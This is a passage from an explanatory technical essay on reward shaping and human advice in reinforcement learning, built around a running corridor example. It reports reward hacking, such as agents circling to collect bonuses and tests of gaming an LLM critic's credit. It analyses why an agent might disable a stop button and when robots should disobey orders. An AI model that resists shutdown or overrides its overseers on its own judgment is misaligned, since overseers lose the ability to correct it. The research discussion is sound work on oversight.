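Both figures are large. The total reward in a session is around 50, of which answer accuracy accounts for at most 5, or 10 in the final session of a conversation. The bound also measures loss across all rewards except the critic's, including the credit for entries, so it can't rule out a policy that gives up all its accuracy. At the start of training, with a weight of 1.2, the published bound is 105.6, more than twice the total reward.

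Jia and colleagues also found that the critic's rewards made up 9.6 per cent of the total size of all the reward terms in the first third of training and 1.8 per cent in the last third. The worst case assumes that one policy gets a perfect score for all 44 decisions and the other gets zero for all of them. Real policies don't differ that much, and using the lowest later score as the reward keeps many of the critic's rewards small.

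A small share doesn't prove that the critic had little influence, however. Training compares eight attempts at the same session and learns from the differences between them. A large reward that all eight receive has no effect, while a small one that varies can decide what the model learns. Habits from early training, when the critic's share was higher, can also persist. The results of removing or changing one part at a time give a better idea of its influence:

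| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 77.5 |
| No payments from the critic | 71.0 |
| Weight on the critic kept at 1.2 | 67.0 |
| Sum of later scores instead of the lowest | 66.1 |

The critic's reward term raised accuracy by 6.5 points, though it never made up more than a tenth of the total reward in any third of training. When Jia and colleagues held the term's weight at its starting level, the results were worse than with no critic. The summed version was also worse than no critic, even though they had scaled its rewards to the same average size. They saw no sign that the model was exploiting the summed scores, so the reason is unclear.

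The researchers also tried five ways to game the credit, such as copying likely questions into the notes or adding instructions to cite an entry. All five lowered accuracy, by 3.1 to 9.4 points. People thought of these tricks in advance, though, and a model under long training may find others.

### Language-model scores as potentials

A language model can also supply a potential, which should make the size of its mistakes irrelevant to the optimal policy. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), a language model divides a task into subgoals, such as "pick up the key" and "open the door". It then scores the agent's progress toward the current subgoal *g* from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant, and the advice reward is

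γ · Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Hounwanou and colleagues state that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any bounded scores, and their proof relies on the usual telescoping sum. But the formula uses the old subgoal in both terms. When the agent completes a subgoal, that step adds the potential for the old one and the next step subtracts the potential for the new one, so the two amounts no longer cancel.

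In the corridor, suppose the plan is to reach B and then G. The potential for the first subgoal is 20 in B and 0 elsewhere, and the potential for the second is 0 everywhere. The step from A to B then earns 0.9 × 20 = 18. The subgoal changes in B, so going back to A brings no penalty. If the language model replans every two moves and sets B as the first subgoal again, the agent can earn another 18. This is above the threshold of 17.1, so the optimal agent circles between A and B. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation.

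The published test could not reveal this problem because its potentials did not depend on a subgoal. It used a world with three states and four sets of potentials, some with values 10 to 20 times the task reward, and the optimal policy stayed the same each time. The final state also kept its potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the published value of the best policy is 0.71, which equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. Keeping this potential did not affect the optimal policy because the task had only one ending. In a task with several endings, a high potential for a bad ending could change the optimal policy, as Grześ showed.

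Hounwanou and colleagues also tested the plans and the software. On 20 small grid-world tasks, a language model with 14 billion parameters always produced a usable list of subgoals, but the lists covered only 54.8 per cent of the steps the researchers had listed as necessary and included an average of 5.3 unrelated subgoals each. A small trial in a version of DoorKey confirmed that the whole system runs, but exposed a mismatch between the plans' wording and the wording the program needed to recognise a completed subgoal. The researchers leave the question of whether their method speeds up learning to a later study.

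### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a program that computes the advice reward, instead of scoring each state itself. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong with these programs. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward move in DoorKey-8x8. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of episodes.

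The 0.02 bonus for moving forward can outweigh a goal worth up to 1. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, an agent that moves forward on every second step and turns in between can earn 0.02 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.0, which is more than the discounted value of a goal that takes many moves to reach. The researchers call this kind of mistake reward flooding. A program that remembers what the agent has already done can avoid it by rewarding each milestone only once, so a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key adds at most 0.2 to an episode.

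The other common mistake was misunderstanding the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. These errors disappeared when the instructions described every action and data field in full.

Given basic instructions, the language model wrote programs in a single attempt that raised the average success rate in DoorKey-8x8 from 2.3 to 58.3 per cent. Success varied widely between programs. When the researchers trained agents with every combination of five programs and five random seeds, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation. In another task, where the agent had to cross a gap in a strip of lava, rewards from the model's programs lowered the success rate from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent.

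Wang and colleagues then let the language model revise its program after short training runs. If a simple test found high reward but few successes, the model received a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task. With up to three revisions, success in DoorKey-8x8 rose to 97.6 per cent. In KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key to reach an object behind a locked door, success rose from 31.2 to 86.7 per cent.

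The warnings may have contributed little. When the researchers removed them but kept a general list of common mistakes in the instructions, the results were 87.6 and 70.7 per cent, differences that could be due to chance. The test also raised false alarms in simulated running tasks, which have no definite criterion for success. It gave a warning after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

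Better instructions and newer models reduced the need for revision. Wang and colleagues gave three language models full instructions and the list of common mistakes from the start, then compared their first programs with revised ones in both tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5's first programs averaged 91.1 per cent in DoorKey-8x8 over ten runs. The reported spread matches nine perfect runs and one at 11 per cent, so even a strong model may occasionally write a reward that keeps the agent from the goal.

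## The price of holding advice down

Suppose two side rooms, D and E, stand in a row between B and C in the corridor. The agent can go straight from B to C or take the longer way through both rooms, and an advisor recommends the rooms. She may think they are a shortcut. Her advice is then a mistaken hint about how to reach the goal, and policy invariance does her no harm in the end, because she wanted a fast route. Or she may know that the rooms take longer and recommend them because a patient is asleep beside the direct route. Her advice is then a preference about how the agent does the task, and policy invariance discards it, however often she repeats it.

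A bonus of 10 for the step from B to D is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the number which one the advisor means. Wu and colleagues say that whether a method should preserve the original policy depends on whether the preferences are guidance or an additional task requirement. An advisor with a preference needs a method that gives up a limited amount of task return.

### A budget for lost task return

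The most direct way to state this compromise is as a constrained problem:

maximise the advice return, subject to task return ≥ (1 − f) × best possible task return

The advice return is the discounted sum of the advice rewards, and *f* is the fraction of the task return that the designer is willing to lose. From B, the direct route takes two steps and gives a task return of 81. The route through the rooms takes four steps and gives 65.61, a loss of 19 per cent. The agent can take the longer route if *f* = 0.2, which requires a task return of at least 64.8, but not if *f* = 0.1, which requires at least 72.9.

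The size of the bonus doesn't affect which routes the agent may take. Whether the advisor gives 10 or 10,000 for entering the rooms, the detour still loses 19 per cent of the task return. The percentage is the same from A, because the two extra steps multiply the return by 0.81 wherever the agent starts, although the loss in points is 15.39 from B and 13.85 from A. Setting the limit as a fraction makes sense only if the best task return is positive. If the best return is −30, 90 per cent of it is −27, which no policy can reach.

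These answers assume that the agent takes the same route every time. The budget limits only the average loss of task return, so an agent that can choose its route at random can take the detour on some runs even if the budget is too small for it to do so on every run. With f = 0.1, the agent can lose 8.1 on average, so it can take the detour through the rooms on 53 per cent of runs. With f = 0.2, always taking the detour leaves 0.81 of the budget unused. If the advisor rewards every entry into D, the agent can use this remainder to circle through the rooms forever on one run in 81. A budget for the average return therefore doesn't guarantee that every run reaches the goal.

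### A weight that adjusts itself

A standard way to solve such a problem is to add a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which puts a price on breaking the constraint. The agent maximises

advice return + λ × (task return − required task return)

After each round of training, the program raises λ if the task return is below the required return and lowers λ if it is above. The required return is a constant, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The agent in effect maximises a composite reward in which the advice has a weight of 1/λ. The program searches for this weight once the designer has chosen the acceptable loss.

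Suppose the bonus for the step from B to D is 10 and the weight on advice is *w*. The direct route is worth 81, the detour is worth 65.61 + 10*w*, and circling through the rooms forever is worth 29.1*w*. The agent takes the direct route if *w* is below 1.54, takes the detour if *w* is between 1.54 and 3.44, and circles if *w* is above 3.44.

With a budget of 10 per cent, the weight rises to 1.54, the agent switches to the detour and exceeds the budget, and the weight falls. The agent keeps alternating between the two routes. With a budget of 20 per cent, the detour uses slightly less than the budget, so the weight keeps rising until it passes 3.44 and the agent starts to circle. The task return then drops to zero and the weight falls. Because this simple procedure finds the limit by crossing it, a designer should check the agent's task return before deciding which version of the policy to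 keep.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a multiplier to control exploration bonuses. Its method, EIPO, has a budget of zero, meaning that the agent maximises the sum of task reward and bonuses but its task return must equal that of the best task policy. The bonuses can therefore act as hints, but the agent can't give up task return to earn larger bonuses.

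Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone as a baseline. The two policies take turns gathering experience, and both learn from it. When the policy trained with bonuses earns less task reward than the baseline, the multiplier α rises, which increases the weight on the task reward, 1 + α. When it earns more, α falls.

The yardstick is only as good as the policy found so far. If neither policy has reached G in the corridor, both have a task return of 0. With no difference between them, nothing raises the multiplier, and an agent circling for bonuses can continue.

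In a small test world, Chen and colleagues put a task reward at the top of a map and objects in a corridor at the bottom. The objects moved each episode, so the agent kept earning novelty bonuses from them. An agent with a fixed weight on the bonuses was distracted and did worse than one with no bonuses. EIPO did better than both. Its multiplier fell for about the first 500,000 steps, while the agent was searching, and rose after about a million, when the agent had found the task reward.

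They then compared methods on 61 Atari games by estimating how often a run with one method would score higher than a run with another. An agent with a fixed weight on its bonuses beat an agent without bonuses 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. EIPO beat the agent without bonuses 65 per cent of the time and a version with steadily fading bonuses 59 per cent of the time. In Carnival, EIPO gave the bonuses more weight late in training, when a fading schedule would have given them less, and its score jumped.

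The evidence is weaker for the games in which exploration helps most. EIPO's mean score there was 436, compared with 427 for the best version with a fixed weight, but both confidence intervals ran from about 100 to almost 900. The gains were less consistent with another kind of exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that EIPO could also balance other added rewards against the task. An advisor's preferences would need a budget above zero, and their experiments did not include one.

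### Task first, advice second

Lexicographic methods rank the rewards instead of weighting them, in the way that a dictionary sorts words by the first letter and looks at the second only when the first is the same. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a separate table of values for each reward. With the task reward first and the advice second, the agent makes each choice in two steps:

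1. It discards every action whose task value is more than a tolerance τ below the best.
2. Among the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest advice value.

The advice values never enter the task values, so the advisor can use numbers of any size. The designer also doesn't need to know what task return is attainable. With a very small tolerance, the advice only breaks ties, so it has no effect in the corridor.

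Skalse and colleagues proved that this method converges to the policy that ranks the rewards correctly if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between two action values and the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates hold. They presumably meant the smallest difference between unequal values. A tie is a difference of zero, so the condition as written rules out ties, and without ties in the task values, the advice would never affect the choice of action.

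They also proved that for any tolerance, the task loss eventually settles at or below τ/(1 − γ). This guarantee is weak if the tolerance is large enough to allow a real preference. Going through D and E loses 15.39 in task value at B, so the tolerance must be at least that high to allow this route, say 16. Turning back from B to A loses the same amount, so the tolerance allows that too. If the advisor rewards the step from A to B, the agent turns back every time and never reaches G.

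The task value of turning back is calculated as if the agent went straight to the goal afterwards, but it never does. The agent loses 15.39 on every second step, and with discounting these losses add up to 15.39/(1 − 0.81) = 81, the whole value of the task. The bound of 160 permits this. A budget for the whole return would include the accumulated loss and rule out an agent that always circles. Skalse and colleagues' other algorithm, which adjusts a policy directly, compares whole returns and uses multipliers like those in EIPO, with a tolerance that shrinks toward zero during training.

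Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that some earlier lexicographic methods could not reach the goal state in practice. They add that these methods had no theoretical guarantees and that the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them.

In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues ranked safety first and performance second, and ran each algorithm ten times in three simulated tasks. One task was a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction a tenth of the time. The lexicographic method that used a neural network instead of value tables was the safest but earned no performance reward. The two versions that adjust a policy directly were about as safe as two of the three rival methods and earned more reward than any of them.

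In the second task, driving through a busy junction, no algorithm avoided collisions better than random actions did. The lexicographic agents still improved on their second reward. So if an agent can't make progress on the task, a lower-ranked advisor's reward may end up determining what it does.

### Steering a robot while it works

With all these methods, a user who changes her mind has to wait for the agent to learn again. In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) present ACORD, a method that instead trains a robot in advance to do its task in a range of styles. The user can then change the style with sliders while the robot works.

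During training, the program sets the sliders at random and changes them from time to time. The robot gets a large penalty if it fails the task and a fixed penalty for any step that makes no progress. On all other steps, it gets a reward for matching the slider settings. In the corridor, the robot would get a penalty for going back and a style reward for going forward.

Rewarding style only when the robot makes progress discourages it from abandoning the task, but doesn't guarantee that it finishes. The style reward has no upper limit, so a large reward for going forward could outweigh the penalty for going back, as in the bicycle example. Rewarding every step of progress can also encourage the robot to make progress slowly. In a simulation with sliders for speed and body angle, a two-legged walker avoided crashing about 94 per cent of the time.

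Sheidlower and colleagues then ran a study with 23 people, in which a robot arm traced a heart and a house with a paintbrush. Each person used three systems. With ACORD, they moved sliders for the height and angle of the brush. With the autonomous robot, they chose one of six styles before it started. With shared autonomy, they steered the height and angle with a hand controller, and the robot nudged the brush toward the style it inferred they wanted.

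Eighty-two per cent of participants agreed that ACORD gave them control over the robot, compared with 73 per cent for shared autonomy and 30 per cent for the autonomous robot. Eighty-three per cent preferred ACORD to the autonomous robot, although the autonomous robot required much less mental effort. Participants had no clear preference between ACORD and shared autonomy.

After each painting was shifted to fit the outline as well as possible, the autonomous robot was the most accurate, followed by ACORD and then shared autonomy. Without the shift, the autonomous robot was the least accurate. Its brush had probably dragged on the paper and painted beside the line, a problem that its training had not covered. People with more control could correct for this.

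Some people also used shared autonomy to paint polka dots instead of an outline, by lifting the brush and letting the robot lower it again. This went against the instructions, but they seem to have enjoyed it. The dots were a failure only if these people wanted an accurate outline.

ACORD's designers choose its sliders before training, and this study had only two. If a user sees a problem that the designers didn't anticipate and no slider controls, the user can't correct it with ACORD.

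### When the task reward is wrong

Suppose there are no side rooms and someone has just poured a new floor between B and C. Crossing it would cause 150 worth of damage, which the task reward does not count. Going on from B is worth 81 in task reward, but its true value is 81 − 150 = −69. Staying away is worth 0.

An advisor sees the wet floor and penalises the step from B to C. She needs a penalty above 81 to stop the agent, but Papudesi and Huber's lower cap holds it at about 40, so the agent crosses the floor. A single cap below 7.29 for the whole task gives the same result, and so does any method with policy invariance. Because these methods guarantee that no advisor can keep the agent from its task, she can't prevent the damage.

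If the agent could go through D and E, the caps for each state and action would be less of an obstacle. The detour loses 15.39, so a penalty of 16 on the wet floor, which the caps allow, would be enough to send the agent through the rooms. The caps block her veto only when it would stop the task altogether, whereas policy invariance would block even the detour.

Papudesi and Huber recognise that the task reward can be wrong. They write that turning a task into a single number often requires simplifications, and that the resulting policy may not do the task correctly. One purpose of their composite reward is to describe the task more accurately, as the advisor sees it. Yet their caps on the advisor's rewards depend on the task reward, which therefore limits how far she can correct it.

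The case for keeping the caps is that the agent can't tell a justified veto from a mistaken one. An advisor who wrongly remembers a wet floor gives the same penalty of 90 as one who can see that the floor is wet. Most of the people who trained Knox and Stone's robots were trying to help, but they left a positive loop in their feedback. A hostile advisor can deliberately choose the most harmful rewards, and if any passer-by can stop a robot, it is easy to make the robot useless. A cap works without anyone first identifying the bad advisors. The designers may also have tested the task reward for months, while the advisor reacts in seconds.

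The case for the veto is that the advisor can see the current situation, which the designers could only guess at. Well-known failures of task rewards include a racing boat in a video game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, and a vacuum cleaner that ejected dust to collect it again. Both are positive loops in the task reward itself. Papudesi and Huber deliberately allow such loops because a patrol robot needs them. Their caps on advisor rewards would therefore also hinder an advisor who tried to stop the boat.

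Ignoring a justified veto could do much more damage than obeying a mistaken one, which loses at most 81 in this example. If crossing the wet floor does damage worth 150, the agent should obey when the veto has more than a 54 per cent chance of being right. If the damage is worth 1,000, a chance of 8.1 per cent is enough. A cap based only on the task reward reflects neither the chance nor the damage. When stopping can also do damage, as with the robot dog that carried medicine to a patient, the agent needs better evidence before it obeys.

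### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot tries to maximise the plan's value to the human, *U*, but doesn't know exactly what that value is.

A human who knows *U* and never makes mistakes will stop the robot only when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

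Suppose the robot at B estimates an 80 per cent chance that the floor is dry and a 20 per cent chance that it is wet. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 81 − 0.2 × 69 = 51. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 81 = 64.8, because the human will stop the robot if the floor is wet. The possibility of a veto therefore adds 13.8.

Human error reduces this benefit. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the floor is wet or dry, waiting is worth 64.8 − 78.6*e*. Waiting is better than acting if *e* is below about 17.6 per cent. A robot that is certain the floor is dry gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the human ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their own model of error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

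A fixed cap suits a robot that is nearly certain of its task reward or has an unreliable advisor, but it is a poor choice for an uncertain robot with a competent advisor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, however, that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

A designer could cap ordinary advice and give a trusted person a separate stop button, but the agent may then learn to avoid the button. The agent loses 81 in task return if it is stopped at B, so if it treats its reward as correct, it has a reason to disable the button if it can. In the off-switch game, the robot keeps the button because it treats the human's decision as evidence about *U*. If the decision were unrelated to *U*, like a lightning strike, the robot would have no reason to prefer waiting. A composite reward doesn't give the agent a reason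 to keep the button either, because it adds the advisor's penalty to the total without changing what the agent believes about the task.

### When disobedience helps

The human makes one decision in the off-switch game, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a long series of orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, though serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. The robot infers her preferences from her orders and can then either follow the latest order or do something else.

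"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a robot's model of the human is correct, choosing the action with the highest expected value does at least as well on average as always obeying. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does strictly better overall, but only by disobeying some orders. The worse the human's orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn from them.

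The result depends on the robot's model including the features of the world that the human might care about. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features still did better than the always-obedient robot, and they obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model.

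If an advisor vetoes a robot's action because the floor is wet, but the robot's model has no feature for wet floors, the robot can't explain the veto by any preference it knows about. It may conclude that she is mistaken and ignore her, although she is right.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to choose the same action. With the right features and a suitable method of estimation, it almost always should. If it often doesn't, the robot's model probably lacks something, and the robot keeps obeying. Robots with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

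Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, and their robots become more independent as they learn. Papudesi and Huber's upper cap works in the opposite direction. It rises with the agent's learned values, so positive advice has the least influence when the agent knows little. Methods that gradually reduce the influence of advice, such as PIES, are closer to Milli and colleagues' recommendation.

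Caps are meant to stop an agent from returning to an earlier state to collect more praise, but the robot in this model can't do that in most of the analysis because each decision is independent of the next. The results show when an agent should trust an order, but not whether it is safe to turn that order into a reward.

### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same reasoning to the task reward. Someone wrote it with certain situations in mind, so they treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations. Their model assumes that

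probability of the stated reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent infers which true rewards could have led the designer to choose the stated reward. If two possible true rewards assign the same value to the training behaviour and differ only in a situation that never came up in training, the stated reward gives no reason to prefer either.

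Suppose the designer tested the robot only when the corridor was dry. The stated reward then gives no information about the damage from crossing a wet floor. If the robot considers damage of 0, 50 and 150 equally likely, going on from B is worth 81, 31 or −69, for an average of 14.3. A robot that maximises the average crosses the floor, while a risk-averse robot that considers only the worst case stays at B.

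Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this kind of inference with risk-averse planning in a grid world with grass, dirt paths and lava that appeared only in the test. A robot that took the stated reward literally drove through the lava, while one that treated the reward as evidence went round it. Exact inference requires the robot to work out how it would behave under every other reward the designer could have written, so they used approximations, for example comparing the stated reward with a small random sample of alternatives.

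*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be risk-averse: planning for the worst case in each state, planning for the worst case over a whole route, and comparing each state's reward with that of a known reference point. Any of them could also make a robot avoid something new but harmless, such as a carpet that wasn't there during testing.

An advisor can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose she objects 90 per cent of the time when crossing would do more harm than good, and 10 per cent of the time when it wouldn't. After an objection, the probability of the worst case rises from 33 to 82 per cent, and the average value of going on falls from 14.3 to about −46. Even a robot that maximises the average now stops, although she hasn't specified the size of any penalty. If she approves, the probability of the worst case falls to about 5 per cent, and a robot that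 maximises the average can cross.

On this view, the right limit on advice depends on the situation. A strict cap is reasonable where the designer has tested the task reward, because the reward is good evidence there. In a new situation the reward is weak evidence, and the same cap can stop advice from overriding a reward value that the designer may never have considered.

### Recent work on refusal

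Recent research on refusal deals mainly with direct orders. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for robots that can refuse commands. One of its reference policies obeys every command, which measures the harm from blind obedience. Another refuses whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. This threshold resembles a cap, but it limits the danger of obeying rather than the size of the advice. In the wet corridor, it would not make the robot overrule a request to stop if stopping was safe.

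In another of the benchmark's scenarios, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can comply, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response for qualities such as appropriateness, safety and trust. A numerical cap has no equivalent of that last offer. It reduces the advisor's penalty without any notice to her, and she may assume that the robot will stay off the wet floor.

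In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) write that machines exist to carry out people's wishes but should also be able to make the right decision on their own. They add that machines are sometimes wrong, so human operators should not accept every refusal. For a capped agent, this would mean letting a trusted person lift the cap in a particular case. The advisor at the wet floor could then stop the robot, but a trusted person who was mistaken could also stop it.
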